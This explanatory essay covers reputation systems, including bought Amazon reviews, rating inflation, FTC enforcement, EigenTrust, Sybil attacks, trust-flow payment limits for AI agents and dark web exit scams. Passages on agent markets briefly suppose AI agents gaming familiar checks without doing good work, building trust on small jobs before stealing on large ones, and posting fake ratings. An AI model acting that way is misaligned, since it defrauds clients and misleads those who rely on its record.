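Researchers usually have to guess which reviews are fake, but *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) is based on watching sellers buy them. Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants monitored private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers, and identified about 1,500 of the products on offer. On a typical day in 2020 there were about 23 such groups, averaging 16,000 members each, though many people probably belonged to several. Facebook sometimes deleted the groups, but they soon reappeared.

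The seller posts a photo of the product and asks for reviews. A volunteer finds the product on Amazon by searching for keywords, since a direct link might alert Amazon, and pays the full price. About ten days later the volunteer posts a five-star review, preferably a long one with photos, and the seller refunds the money through PayPal. Sellers added a commission for about 15% of products, and it averaged $6.24. Amazon labels the review a "verified purchase" because the reviewer really did buy the product, although many reviewers never use the product or even open the box.

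*Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) found that the reviewers, known in the trade as "jennies", belonged to six Facebook groups on average, and that 75% had first learned of the trade from targeted Facebook advertisements.

He and colleagues calculated how many extra sales a seller needs to recover the cost of one bought review. Let λ be the share of the price left after the cost of making the product. Let c be Amazon's commission, t the sales tax and f the PayPal fee, all as shares of the price. If the reviewer gets a refund but no extra cash, the seller breaks even at

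(1 − λ + t + f + c) / (λ − c) extra sales.

If a $25 product costs $15 to make and Amazon's commission is 8%, a bought review costs the seller about $19.40 ($15 for the product and $4.40 in tax and fees). An ordinary sale earns $8, so the seller needs 2.4 extra sales to recover that cost. If the product cost $20 to make, the seller would need about eight. At the same price, buying reviews is therefore more profitable for sellers whose products are cheaper to make, and those products are often worse.

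### What happened to ratings and sales

After a seller started recruiting reviewers, the product's average weekly rating rose from about 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of new reviews each week almost doubled. Estimated sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. The gain in ratings faded within two to four weeks, but the product's higher place in Amazon's search results lasted much longer.

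Many sellers also cut their prices and advertised more at the same time, so the reviews might not have caused the extra sales. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used a purge in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. The sellers of 74 products happened to start recruiting reviewers around then, and their products gained few or no reviews. The researchers compared these products with similar ones whose sellers had recruited at other times.

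Amazon ranks products by sales, with 1 as the best seller. The unlucky products' rank number rose by about 22%, while the others' fell by about 16%. The bought reviews therefore made the number about 31% lower than it would have been without them. He and colleagues call this a 45.5% reduction, but that is the same gap measured from the lower number. When they pretended the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, the difference disappeared, as it should if the deletions were responsible. The comparison group was small, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

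After sellers stopped buying reviews, sales fell and average ratings dropped below their level when the sellers began buying them. The share of one-star reviews rose, most of all for new products. Among products on sale for less than 60 days when their sellers began buying reviews, more than 20% of reviews were one-star two months after the sellers stopped.

He and colleagues also trained a program to distinguish one-star reviews written before the recruiting from those written after it. It was right at least 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The later reviews more often used words such as "broke" and "waste money", while the earlier ones tended to mention features of particular products.

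Some of those one-star reviews may have come from buyers who wanted to lower an inflated average. Even these reviews point to harm, He and colleagues argue, because the buyer had either paid too much or missed a better product. Ratings are still an indirect measure of harm, and the study did not test the products.

### Which businesses cheat

Most products whose sellers bought reviews were neither new nor obvious failures. The table compares them with other products in the same search results at the time their sellers started recruiting reviewers.

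| | Products with bought reviews | Other products |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 4.4 stars | 4.2 stars |
| Rated below four stars | 14% | 19.5% |
| Median number of reviews | 45 | 59 |
| Median time on sale | 156 days | 466 days |
| Median price | $24 | $21 |

Only 94 of the roughly 1,500 products were in their first month on Amazon, and almost none came from a well-known brand. The high ratings may partly reflect reviews bought earlier, which the researchers did not see.

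Restaurants on the review site Yelp seem to cheat for more defensive reasons. *Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) estimated fake reviews from the ones that Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious. Filtered reviews were more common for restaurants with low ratings or more close competitors, and least common for chains, whose customers already know the name. The software filtered out about 16% of reviews. A Boston University summary treats that as the minimum share of fakes, but the filter could have caught honest reviews as well as missed fake ones.

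Some restaurants also posted fake negative reviews of their rivals. This seems to be rare on Amazon, at least in the Facebook groups, where *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024) found sellers buying only positive reviews. According to He and colleagues, this is because a seller would have to pay full price for a rival's product to get a verified negative review of it, and the rival's lost sales would be spread over many other competitors. Requiring a purchase before a rating may therefore do more to stop sellers from attacking rivals than from praising themselves.

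### The argument that ratings still work

Fake reviews do not necessarily make ratings less informative. In a model by the economist Dellarocas, cited by He and colleagues, the highest-quality sellers buy the most fake reviews. This happens if each improvement in a seller's rating brings in more extra customers than the last one did, so that sellers with good ratings gain the most from a boost. Search rankings could have this effect, because a small improvement near the top may move a product onto the first page. Bought reviews would then work like advertising and could help a good new product find its first customers.

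Imperfect ratings can still be useful, as the baseball card study and Hui, Klein and Stahl's model suggested for eBay. The Amazon products with bought reviews also started with slightly better ratings than their competitors.

Sellers' ratings on Amazon fell after they stopped buying reviews, and one-star ratings rose most sharply for new products, whose sellers had the best excuse for buying reviews. If good sellers were using bought reviews to get started, their ratings should have held up. The evidence from Amazon is therefore against the idea that bought reviews are harmless advertising.

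Ratings can also be accurate for most products and still lead many buyers to bad ones. Suppose 100 products have 4.5 stars, where 90 deserve the rating and the sellers of the other 10 bought it. If those 10 appear higher in the search results and each sells three times as many units as each of the others, they account for a quarter of all purchases. Knowing that some ratings are bought doesn't help buyers much unless they know which ones. Honest sellers further down the page also lose business. A measure of how well ratings predict quality on average would miss both harms.

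### When honest raters become lenient

Ratings can also rise without cheating. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017) studied an online marketplace where employers hire freelancers and rate them afterwards. Scores had risen sharply over the years, and many freelancers were at or near the maximum. A later version of the paper, *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022), found that average ratings had risen substantially in five online marketplaces.

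To check whether scores had risen because freelancers were doing better work, Filippas and colleagues compared public scores with other signs of employers' satisfaction. One was a private rating that the marketplace collected alongside the public one but did not show to the freelancer or to future employers. Better work should have raised both ratings, but if employers were just being more generous in public, the public rating should have risen faster.

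If the average public score rises by one star and the comparison measure suggests that better work explains 0.6 stars of the rise, the other 0.4 comes from lower standards. On the real marketplace, Filippas and colleagues attributed at least 35% to 45% of the rise to lower standards. The estimate is a minimum because the comparison measure may also have become more generous, which would make it overstate how much the work had improved.

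Filippas and colleagues attribute the rise in ratings to the harm a low rating can do to a freelancer. When freelancers' scores vary widely, four stars out of five is a respectable result, but once most have five, future employers take four as a warning. An employer who was fairly satisfied and doesn't want to hurt the freelancer's prospects therefore gives five, which raises the average and makes a four look even worse. The researchers point out that ratings work because they can do harm, but employers' reluctance to do that harm makes ratings less effective over time.

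Employers were candid in their private ratings while nobody else could see them, but when the marketplace began to make this feedback public, those scores started to inflate too. Freelancers' work is unlikely to have started improving at the same moment, so the change is good evidence that publication itself made employers more lenient.

A marketplace could keep ratings private and use them only to decide which suppliers to recommend, much as Nosko and Tadelis advised eBay to do with its unrated sales. AI clients might not mind hurting a supplier's prospects, but they would still have a reason to rate generously if suppliers refused to work for clients that gave low ratings.

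### Finding and removing fake reviews

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on the products that He and colleagues followed. The deletions seemed well aimed. Most of the deleted reviews had five stars, and they were longer and had more photos than the reviews that stayed up, so looking detailed did not protect a review. But half of the deleted reviews had been up for more than 53 days, while half of the sellers' drives to recruit reviewers lasted six days or less, so the seller had usually made the extra sales before Amazon acted.

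He et al. saw little sign that Amazon banned the sellers or moved their products down the search results. They suggest that Amazon lower a product's search position whenever it deletes the product's fake reviews, which could make buying reviews unprofitable. Their figures are from 2019 to 2021, and Amazon's methods may have changed since. A lawsuit by Amazon later led Facebook to remove most of the more than 100 groups found in the 2021 study of jennies.

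Amazon can also look at who writes the reviews. A jenny who works for several sellers creates a link between their products, even if each review looks genuine. The deletions in the March 2020 purge were concentrated on particular reviewers rather than particular products.

### The US rule on fake reviews

In August 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a rule that lets it seek fines from businesses that knowingly use fake reviews. Without fines, the FTC (2024) argued, suing one business at a time might not be enough of a deterrent. The rule took effect that October. It forbids businesses to:

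- write or sell reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, including reviews generated by AI
- buy reviews that they know, or should know, are fake
- offer payment or discounts on condition that a review is positive or negative
- use threats to suppress bad reviews, or hide them while implying that all reviews are on show

The trade in the Facebook groups breaks the third of these, because the refund depends on a five-star rating. A business may still ask all its customers for reviews. The ban on buying fake reviews does not cover websites that merely host them, so Amazon is not liable under it for reviews that its sellers buy. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), a standard letter to suspected offenders, lists a maximum fine of $53,088 per violation.

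Enforcement began slowly. By December 2025, the FTC had sent ten warning letters and alleged a violation in only one case, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). That case, against Growth Cave, concerned testimonials from people who had not disclosed that they worked for the company.

A larger case followed in April 2026, when the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements meant to make children taller, of publishing several thousand five-star reviews written by its own employees. The final order set a penalty of $4 million but required the company and its owners to pay only $750,000, because they could not afford the rest. That payment also settled charges about the company's health claims. If there were 3,000 fake reviews, it comes to $250 per review.

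In May the US government and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service. The FTC alleges that it created thousands of listings for nonexistent home repair companies, then added fake five-star reviews to dilute customers' real one-star reviews. Often no technician turned up, and some who did were unqualified and did dangerous work. The fake reviews were part of a scheme that directly harmed customers, and that harm is hard to see in ratings data alone.

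The largest settlement came in November, when the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* that the allegations also covered delivery times and the origin of its cotton, so the sum does not measure what fake reviews cost. Shein did not admit liability.

The National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) notes that plaintiffs are also bringing private class actions over similar conduct under state laws. But a few cases cannot show whether fake reviews have become less common. Small foreign sellers may be particularly hard to deter. He et al. found trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products they studied, and 84% of those products came from sellers in China.

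### Reviews written by AI

The measurements of bought reviews on Amazon and Yelp were made before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so they do not show how much language models have changed the trade. The change is probably greatest on sites that accept reviews without a purchase, because writing a convincing review was most of the work there and a language model can now do it for almost nothing. On Amazon, most of the price of a bought review is the product itself, which software that writes the text does not reduce.

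The FTC's rule treats an AI-generated review like any other fake review if it describes a customer who doesn't exist. In 2024 the FTC also banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a tool that generates reviews. LexBlog reports that the FTC later reversed the ban, concluding that the facts did not support its complaint and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Businesses that post fake reviews are still liable.

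Better writing makes fake reviews harder to spot from their text, but it does not hide which accounts reviewed which products, or when. Those patterns should remain useful for detection unless each fake review comes from a new account.

Bought ratings could be even cheaper in a market of AI agents. If a service costs almost nothing to run, λ is close to 1, and by He and colleagues' formula the seller needs only about 0.2 extra sales to break even on each bought review. The profit from one real sale would then cover five bought reviews, even with the same tax and fees as on Amazon. The seller could also run the reviewing agents itself instead of recruiting people on Facebook. This weakness matters for public registries of agent ratings such as ERC-8004. A market could make fake deals more expensive by charging a higher commission, but at 30% the seller would still need only about 0.6 extra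 sales per review to break even, and honest sellers would pay the commission too.

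## EigenTrust: computing a score from who trusts whom

EigenTrust, an algorithm from 2003, gives more weight to ratings from trusted participants. Simpler scores differ in how they adjust for the number of ratings, but they count every rating equally, so sellers can profit from buying reviews from fake customers.

### Averages and the beta score

A plain average scores an agent by the share of its reports that are good. An agent with one good report scores 100%, the same as an agent with 1,000 good reports and no bad ones. The agent with one report also scores higher than an agent with nine good reports and one bad one, which gets 90%. But one good report is weak evidence, because an agent that fails half its jobs has an even chance of getting its first one right.

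The beta score, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed for reputation systems in 2002, corrects for this. With r good reports and s bad ones,

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

One good report gives 2/3, or about 0.67. Nine good and one bad give 10/12, or about 0.83, so the longer record now scores higher. A thousand good reports give 0.999. The formula adds one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one to every record. It comes from assuming that all success rates between 0 and 100% are equally likely at the start, updating that belief with each report, and taking the average.

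An agent with no reports has a beta score of 0.5. That helps honest newcomers, but an agent with one good report and four bad ones scores only 0.29 and would do better by starting over under a new identity. The beta score also ignores who wrote each report. An operator with 100 fake clients could give its own agent a score of 0.99 before the agent had done any work.

### How EigenTrust weighs opinions

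Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks such as Gnutella, whose members, called peers, downloaded files from one another's computers (*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, 2003). No company ran Gnutella, and some peers answered almost any search with a fake file that did not work. EigenTrust rates peers instead of files because a malicious peer can produce endless new fakes.

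Each peer starts from its own experience. Peer i's local trust in peer j is the number of satisfactory downloads minus the number of unsatisfactory ones:

s_ij = sat(i, j) − unsat(i, j).

The next step, normalisation, turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1, counting any negative number as zero:

c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0).

If peer A's good downloads outnumber its bad ones by nine from B and by one from X, A gives B 0.9 of its trust and X 0.1. This normalisation limits the effect of lying, because a peer that reports a million good downloads from an accomplice still has only one unit of trust to give. But it discards information. A peer that cheated A and a peer that A has never met both get zero, and B's share does not show whether B is excellent or just better than X.

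A can then ask the peers it trusts for their opinions, weighting each opinion by how much A trusts that peer. It can also ask the peers they trust, and so on through the network. Kamvar and colleagues compare this to a program that crawls from peer to peer, moving to each one with a probability equal to its share of the current peer's trust. A peer's global score is the fraction of time the crawler spends at that peer.

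The crawler could get stuck in a group of malicious peers that trust only one another. To prevent this, the network's designers choose a few peers they already trust, such as its first members. At each step, the crawler jumps back to one of these with probability a. If p lists how the jumps are divided among the trusted peers, the scores t satisfy

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap.

C is the table of all the shares c_ij, and Cᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, so multiplying by it adds up the trust each peer receives. EigenTrust solves the equation by starting with t equal to p, computing the right-hand side, using the result as the new t, and repeating until the scores settle. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, this took fewer than ten rounds. If a peer trusts nobody, EigenTrust assigns its trust to the starting set p.

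### A network of four peers

Suppose A gives B 0.9 of its trust and X 0.1, while B trusts only A. X and Y belong to a cheat and trust only each other. With a = 0.2 and p split equally between A and B, the equation becomes:

- t_A = 0.8 t_B + 0.1
- t_B = 0.8 × 0.9 t_A + 0.1
- t_X = 0.8 × (0.1 t_A + t_Y)
- t_Y = 0.8 t_X

| Round | A | B | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
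| 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Final | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

With a = 0, X and Y would end up with all the trust. The crawler would have a one in ten chance of moving to X each time it visited A, and after that it could never leave the pair.

The jumps limit how much trust a closed group can hold. If the group contains none of the trusted peers, its total score is (1 − a)/a times the trust that outsiders give it. Here A passes on a tenth of its 0.42, or 0.042, so X and Y have a combined score of four times that, or 0.17. Adding 1,000 more fake peers behind X would not raise the total unless they gained trust from outside the group. A lower a gives weaker protection. At a = 0.05, X and Y would hold about half of all the trust.

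The choice of p matters even more. If the designers mistakenly put X in the starting set instead of B, X and Y would hold 59% of the trust even with a = 0.2. Kamvar and colleagues therefore suggest choosing very few trusted peers, and leave open how best to select them. An agent market could choose them from agents that had passed a strict entry check.

### What happened in the simulations

Kamvar and colleagues measured harm as the share of downloads that delivered an inauthentic file. Their main simulations had 63 good peers, three of them trusted from the start, and malicious peers made up between 0% and 70% of the network. Good peers mistakenly passed on an inauthentic file 5% of the time.

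When 40% of peers were malicious and downloaders chose at random, about 87% of downloads were bad. When downloaders used EigenTrust scores, about 10% were bad, mostly because good peers made mistakes. Malicious peers did no better by agreeing to trust one another. Without the trusted starting set, that agreement would have greatly raised their scores.

A peer's chance of being chosen for a download rose in proportion to its score, because always picking the peer with the highest score would have sent nearly all the traffic to that peer. Peers with a score of zero shared a 10% chance of being chosen, so that newcomers could earn trust.

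In a network with 53 good peers and 20 malicious ones, the malicious peers did the most damage when they sent a good file half the time, and 28% of downloads were then bad. The drawback for the attackers is that they must supply files that honest users want.

The attackers did more damage per good upload when they divided the work. Some malicious peers acted as spies, sending only good files and giving all their trust to accomplices that sent only bad ones. With 500 good uploads, this strategy caused around 5,000 bad downloads, compared with about 2,500 for camouflage. It works because EigenTrust is built on the assumption that a peer that provides good files will also rate others honestly.

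Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge two further weaknesses. First, an attacker can fill the newcomers' pool with thousands of identities and replace each one after it sends a bad file. These identities also leave honest newcomers with little chance of being chosen. Second, a peer that sends a virus once in every 100 files keeps a high score. This second weakness would be serious in a market because EigenTrust ignores the value of transactions, so an agent could build up trust on small jobs and keep most of it after stealing on a large one.

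The simulations assume that everyone calculates the scores correctly. Because the network has no central computer, several other peers calculate each peer's score and settle disagreements by majority vote. Kamvar and colleagues warn that a group controlling more than 40% of the network could corrupt the result. Unlike the planning agent with its wrong contract summary, the simulated downloaders could also recognise a bad file, so they could always report it.

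### Why extra identities are hard to stop

One person can control 40% of a network by running enough identities. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making each identity hard to create, for example by requiring the applicant to read distorted text that a computer cannot. This test would not work in an agent market, because AI models can read such text, and a test that did keep out software would also keep out the honest agents.

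John Douceur, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, proved in 2002 that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a Sybil attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. If each applicant must solve a problem that keeps an ordinary laptop busy for a minute, a machine 1,000 times as fast can pass as 1,000 applicants in that minute. If the tests take place at different times, even a single laptop can pass repeatedly under different names. Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers does not prevent the attack either, because enough fake members can vouch for more fakes.

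Douceur proposed certification by a trusted authority as the remedy. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of 90 papers either recommended certification or described the problem without solving it. In an agent market, a check on each agent's legal owner could serve as the certification.

If a market can't keep extra identities out, it can try to use a score that participants can't improve by adding them. Traupman defines a symmetric score as one that stays the same when the participants are relabelled, so it depends only on the pattern of ratings. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no useful symmetric score can guarantee that a participant never improves its rank by adding identities. A score that ranked everyone equally would meet the guarantee but tell clients nothing.

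The proof works by copying the whole network. Suppose Mallory ranks below Alice. Mallory creates a fake version of every participant, including Alice, and makes the fakes rate one another exactly as the real participants do. Fake Alice has the same position in the copy as Alice has in the original. A symmetric score depends only on position in the network, so it must rank the two equally. Mallory controls fake Alice, and so now has an identity that ranks as high as the real Alice.

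*Network Economics*, a lecture course by Loiseau (2016), gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric score is safe even if each attacker can add only one identity instead of copying a large network. PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages, is a symmetric score. It uses nearly the same equation as EigenTrust, but its random jumps can land on any page. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) reports that a page can often raise its PageRank by a factor of three to four by linking only to one partner page that links back.

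EigenTrust with a fixed starting set treats certain named peers differently, so it is not symmetric and the theorem does not apply. The same trick still works to some extent. In the four-peer example, X scores 0.09 with Y and would score 0.04 without it.

Hopcroft and Sheldon remove this advantage by scoring each participant on the probability that the crawler reaches it at least once before the next jump, so keeping the crawler in a loop afterwards does not raise the score. In the four-peer example, X would score 0.17 with or without Y. Fake identities can still help if the crawler's jumps can land on them, but not if all jumps go to a fixed trusted set.

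Hopcroft and Sheldon also point out that Cheng and Friedman's standard is very strict, because a score fails if anyone can ever gain even one place in the ranking. A market may be able to accept a score that fails this standard if it can limit how much an attacker gains.

### Limiting losses with trust capacity

One way to set such a limit is to treat trust as a flow through a network. Each participant extends a fixed amount of trust to others, and a seller's score is the largest amount that can flow to it from the buyer. Any trust that reaches an attacker's fake identities must pass through links from honest participants, so adding more fakes does not increase the amount that can reach them.

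Loiseau notes that this maximum-flow score prevents attackers from raising their own scores but not from improving their rank. Suppose a buyer's trust gives Mallory a score of 10 and Alice a score of 11, of which 6 comes directly and 5 comes through Mallory. If Mallory transfers the link to Alice to a fake identity that nobody trusts, Alice drops to 6 and Mallory outranks her. But if the market uses the score only to limit payments, the higher rank doesn't let Mallory take any more money.

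*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) applies this idea to payments between AI agents. It is meant for open markets such as ERC-8004, where a study linked most raters to suspected coordinated campaigns. It builds on Bazaar, a 2011 system for limiting fraud in ordinary online marketplaces.

In AgentValve, trust is an amount of money. Suppose a cheat controls a group of agents, and only two honest agents extend trust to the group, $10 each. The cheat can create any number of identities and have them extend $1,000 of trust to one another. Honest agents still can't have more than $20 at risk with the group at any one time, because every payment must use trust from one of those two links.

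A buyer first finds one or more paths of trust to the seller with enough capacity for the payment. A program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, checks the paths, pays the seller and reserves the capacity so that no other payment can use it. The buyer's feedback then decides what happens to the reservation:

- After positive feedback, the capacity becomes available again, and the buyer's direct trust in the seller grows by the amount of the payment.
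- After neutral feedback, or none before a deadline, the capacity becomes available again without growing.
- After negative feedback, the capacity is gone for good.

Zhang and colleagues tested the limit with up to 10,000 fake identities. Under two simpler policies, one that counted positive reports and one that added up the value of the reported deals, 10,000 identities could attract 10,000 times as much money as one. Under AgentValve, they could attract only the same amount as one. The test confirms that the software enforces the limit, which Zhang and colleagues also proved mathematically, but it does not measure fraud in a working market.

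New sellers can buy their first capacity with a nonrefundable fee. A $50 fee buys $50 of trust from one of a few agents that the market trusts from the start, so a seller that immediately steals $50 makes no profit, however many identities it uses. But five satisfied customers who spend $50 each then add $250 of capacity at no further charge, so a good reputation makes cheating more tempting, as in Gatta and colleagues' model.

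The limit applies to the money at risk at one time, not to total losses over time. Zhang and colleagues warn that a buyer may not recognise a failure before the feedback deadline. If the deadline were a week and nobody noticed the fraud, the cheat with $20 of capacity could take $20 every week, or $1,040 in a year. A deceived buyer that left positive feedback would also raise the seller's capacity. AgentValve pays the seller at once and does not refund the buyer.

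Malicious buyers can also attack the system by leaving false negative feedback, which destroys trust between honest agents. They must first pay honest agents to gain their capacity. If a path can have at most six links, each dollar the attackers pay can destroy at most $5 of trust between honest agents. The attack may cost them less than they pay, since they also receive services and may get refunds.

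AgentValve's limits also block honest trade. Zhang and colleagues built a test network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. Even the loosest path limits they tested allowed only 50 of 100 sample payments. For 44 of the 50 blocked payments, the network did not have enough trust to carry the payment by any route. In a denser artificial network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, the same limits allowed every payment. The system would therefore work worst in a new market, where agents have few earlier dealings.

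The fee for approving a common payment on Ethereum was between 4 and 21 cents. That would be small for a $50 job, but the payments Hodge traced between programs averaged about 26 cents.

### Records for different kinds of work

All these scores combine an agent's dealings into one measure of trust. The spies in the EigenTrust simulations exploited this by using their record as reliable suppliers to gain influence as raters. Even among honest agents, skill at one task may be a poor guide to skill at another.

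*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record, or "card", for each kind of work. In its example, a client needs a security audit of a program that controls $10 million. One candidate has done 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, according to automated tests. The other has done 50 debugging jobs with an 88% success rate, and 30 security audits, of which expert reviewers approved 85%.

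If the client pooled all the jobs, the first agent would have a beta score of about 0.92 and the second about 0.86, so the client would hire the first agent, the debugging specialist. If the client counted only security audits, the second agent would score about 0.83, while the first, which has no record of audits, would score 0.5.

Each report would also state how the work was checked, and stronger checks would count for more. Suppose the first agent had completed ten security audits, but only an automated scanner had checked them. If the market counted ten scans as one expert review, the agent would have the equivalent of at most one good report, and a beta score of at most 0.67. The client could then reject the agent or require a larger stake. Weighting reports this way would also make fake clients less useful, because their praise would count for little without a strong check.

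*AgentReputation*, published in May 2026, proposes a design but reports no experiments. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard way to define kinds of work or measure the strength of a check. Agents might learn to pass familiar checks without doing good work, and a dishonest reviewer could approve a partner's work. For high-stakes jobs, they suggest assigning reviewers at random and having others verify the results independently.

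Separate cards also make each record shorter. An agent with 100 jobs spread over ten kinds of work averages only ten per card, and it counts as a newcomer whenever it starts a new kind of work. Chishti and colleagues suggest demonstration tasks, low-risk first jobs or larger stakes for such agents, but leave the right balance to experiments.

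## Dark web markets: reputation when a seller can vanish

Since 2011, people have traded illegal drugs on websites that hide who their users are. A cheated buyer can't go to the police or a court, and a seller with a bad record can open a new account. These dark web markets are therefore the closest human counterpart to a market of AI agents whose owners nobody can find. Human sellers are slower than AI agents, though, because they have to pack and post every order.

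### How often deals went wrong

Buyers on these sites rate sellers much as eBay buyers do. *The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets* (Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin, 2017) analysed more than 1.5 million rated drug sales on five markets. The earliest was Silk Road, the first large market of this kind, which the FBI closed in October 2013. The median price on each market was around £40.

Depending on the dark web market, between 94.5% and 96.9% of ratings were positive and between 1.2% and 2.9% were negative. Only 0.3% of ratings in Cabral and Hortaçsu's eBay sample were negative, but eBay's buyers had legal protection.

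Bhaskar and colleagues also sorted the comments on 32,574 negative ratings from four of the markets. About 60% were about delivery, 29% about scams and 7% about the quality of the product. This means buyers reported a scam in about 7 of every 1,000 rated sales. The true rate could be higher, since the data do not show how many cheated buyers left no rating.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared online drug sales with street purchases that US undercover police made between 1981 and 2003 and sent to a laboratory. About 8.2% of street heroin purchases and 7.2% of street cocaine purchases were rip-offs. Online, negative ratings ranged from 0.9% to 3.2% for heroin and from 1.4% to 3.8% for cocaine. They conclude that quality was substantially higher online. But a laboratory measured quality on the street while customers judged it online, which weakens the comparison because a customer who can't tell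 that a drug is weak may rate it well. A fairer comparison would use laboratory tests for online purchases too, much as Jin and Kato tested baseball cards bought on eBay.

### Escrow and the exit scam

Most of these markets offered escrow, holding the buyer's money until the order arrived. Some sellers, often those with good reputations, asked for payment in advance instead.

Andrei and Veltri (2025), in *Signalling strategies and opportunistic behaviour*, studied whether escrow was associated with less fraud, using about 1.15 million AlphaBay reviews collected in January 2017. They counted a review as reporting a scam if it contained a word such as "scammer" or "cheat". Scam reports were about 21% rarer for sales with escrow than for sales paid in advance, after allowing for the seller's ratings, the price and the type of product. Sellers with a higher share of positive reviews also had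 fewer scam reports. Scam reports fell steeply over a seller's first 100 days on the market and more slowly over the next 500.

Cheerful product descriptions with a varied vocabulary were associated with more scam reports. Sellers can produce such descriptions with almost no effort, and a language model could write one for every agent in a market.

This comes closer to measuring harm than a study of prices would, but it doesn't prove that escrow prevented fraud, because sellers chose which payment methods to accept and honest ones had less to fear from escrow. A word count can also count "not a scammer" as a complaint.

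Sellers and markets can both run exit scams, in which they use the trust they have built to collect money and then disappear. A seller does this by accepting payment for orders it never sends. Its score stays high while buyers wait for delivery, so the last victims see a good record, as did the last customers of some departing eBay sellers. Escrow prevents this kind of theft, but the market's operators then hold the money and can steal it themselves.

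Bhaskar and colleagues list 83 dark web markets that opened and closed between 2011 and early 2017. They attribute 37 of the closures to scams and only 7 to police shutdowns. Most of the markets were small, but some of the largest also ended in scams.

When the FBI closed Silk Road, its users moved to two smaller rivals, Sheep Marketplace and Black Market Reloaded. Sheep's drug listings almost doubled in 13 days, from 4,358 to 8,457, and soon afterwards the market vanished with its users' money. Black Market Reloaded could not handle the extra traffic and also closed, but its operators announced the closure and gave users time to withdraw their funds.

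The best-known exit scam took place in March 2015 at Evolution, then the largest market, with almost half of all drug listings. Its operators blocked withdrawals, blaming technical problems, and took the site offline within a week. Bhaskar and colleagues cite a report that the operators took more than $12 million. Eschenbaum and Liebert (2021), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, put the figure at about $34 million.

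Evolution's weekly sales were just over $4 million. If it charged 6.23% commission, as Silk Road did at first, it earned about $250,000 a week. A theft of $12 million would equal about 48 weeks of commission, and a theft of $34 million more than two and a half years. Evolution had been open for only 14 months, and its operators could not be sure that the police wouldn't shut it down within another year.

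Buyers and sellers kept trading after Evolution closed. Five weeks later, the remaining markets had 43,622 drug listings, slightly more than all the markets, including Evolution, had before the closure. The count shows how quickly sellers moved, but it doesn't measure how much users lost.

One way to prevent such thefts is to require two of the three parties (buyer, seller and market) to approve each release of money, so that the operators can't take it alone. Bhaskar and colleagues found that traders hardly used this option, possibly because it made each deal more trouble. A proposed standard for AI agents, ERC-8183, has a separate evaluator decide whether the provider gets paid or the client gets a refund. This protects clients only if the evaluator is honest and can recognise bad work.

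### What losing a record costs

Bhaskar and colleagues tracked 5,094 sellers month by month, comparing each seller's sales with their own sales at other times. If 10% of a seller's ratings were negative in one month, sales were about 20% lower the next month. Sellers with worse ratings were also more likely to leave the market, though some may have returned under new names. As on eBay, worsening service could explain some of the lost sales.

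In *Order without Law*, Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten (2017) studied another market and found that sellers with better ratings charged higher prices and sold faster than those with a bad record or none. They conclude that reputation can give anonymous traders an incentive to cooperate without law enforcement. Like most of the research on eBay, their study measures the rewards for a good rating, not how often sellers cheat.

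Evolution's collapse was a cleaner test of a rating's value, because honest sellers lost their ratings through no fault of their own. Those who moved to Agora, the other large market, had to open new accounts there. Eschenbaum and Liebert identified these sellers by the encryption keys they publish so buyers can message them privately.

These sellers' prices fell by up to 9% on average, with the largest drop after seven to nine weeks. Prices had recovered after about 13 weeks, roughly the time a new seller needed to build up a high rating. The average seller lost about $4,800 in revenue. The sudden arrival of so many sellers on Agora could also have pushed prices down, but the timing of the recovery suggests that the missing ratings contributed to the drop.

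Simpler comparisons of ratings and prices on these markets, including Eschenbaum and Liebert's own, found little or no effect. Other differences between sellers may have hidden the effect of the rating, a problem the forced move largely avoids.

At around £40 an order, $4,800 is the revenue from roughly 75 orders. A seller who could collect payment in advance for several hundred orders would have gained more by vanishing than they lost by starting again. But a cheat would probably lose more than these sellers did, because a cheat would have to give up their old name and keys. These sellers could keep theirs, so former customers could still recognise them.

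Part of a seller's reputation can survive a move to a new market. On Abraxas, Agora and AlphaBay, the sellers who kept their identity when their market closed were mostly successful ones, and their past record gave them an advantage over other new arrivals. A portable record gives sellers a reason to behave well even when they expect their current market to close.

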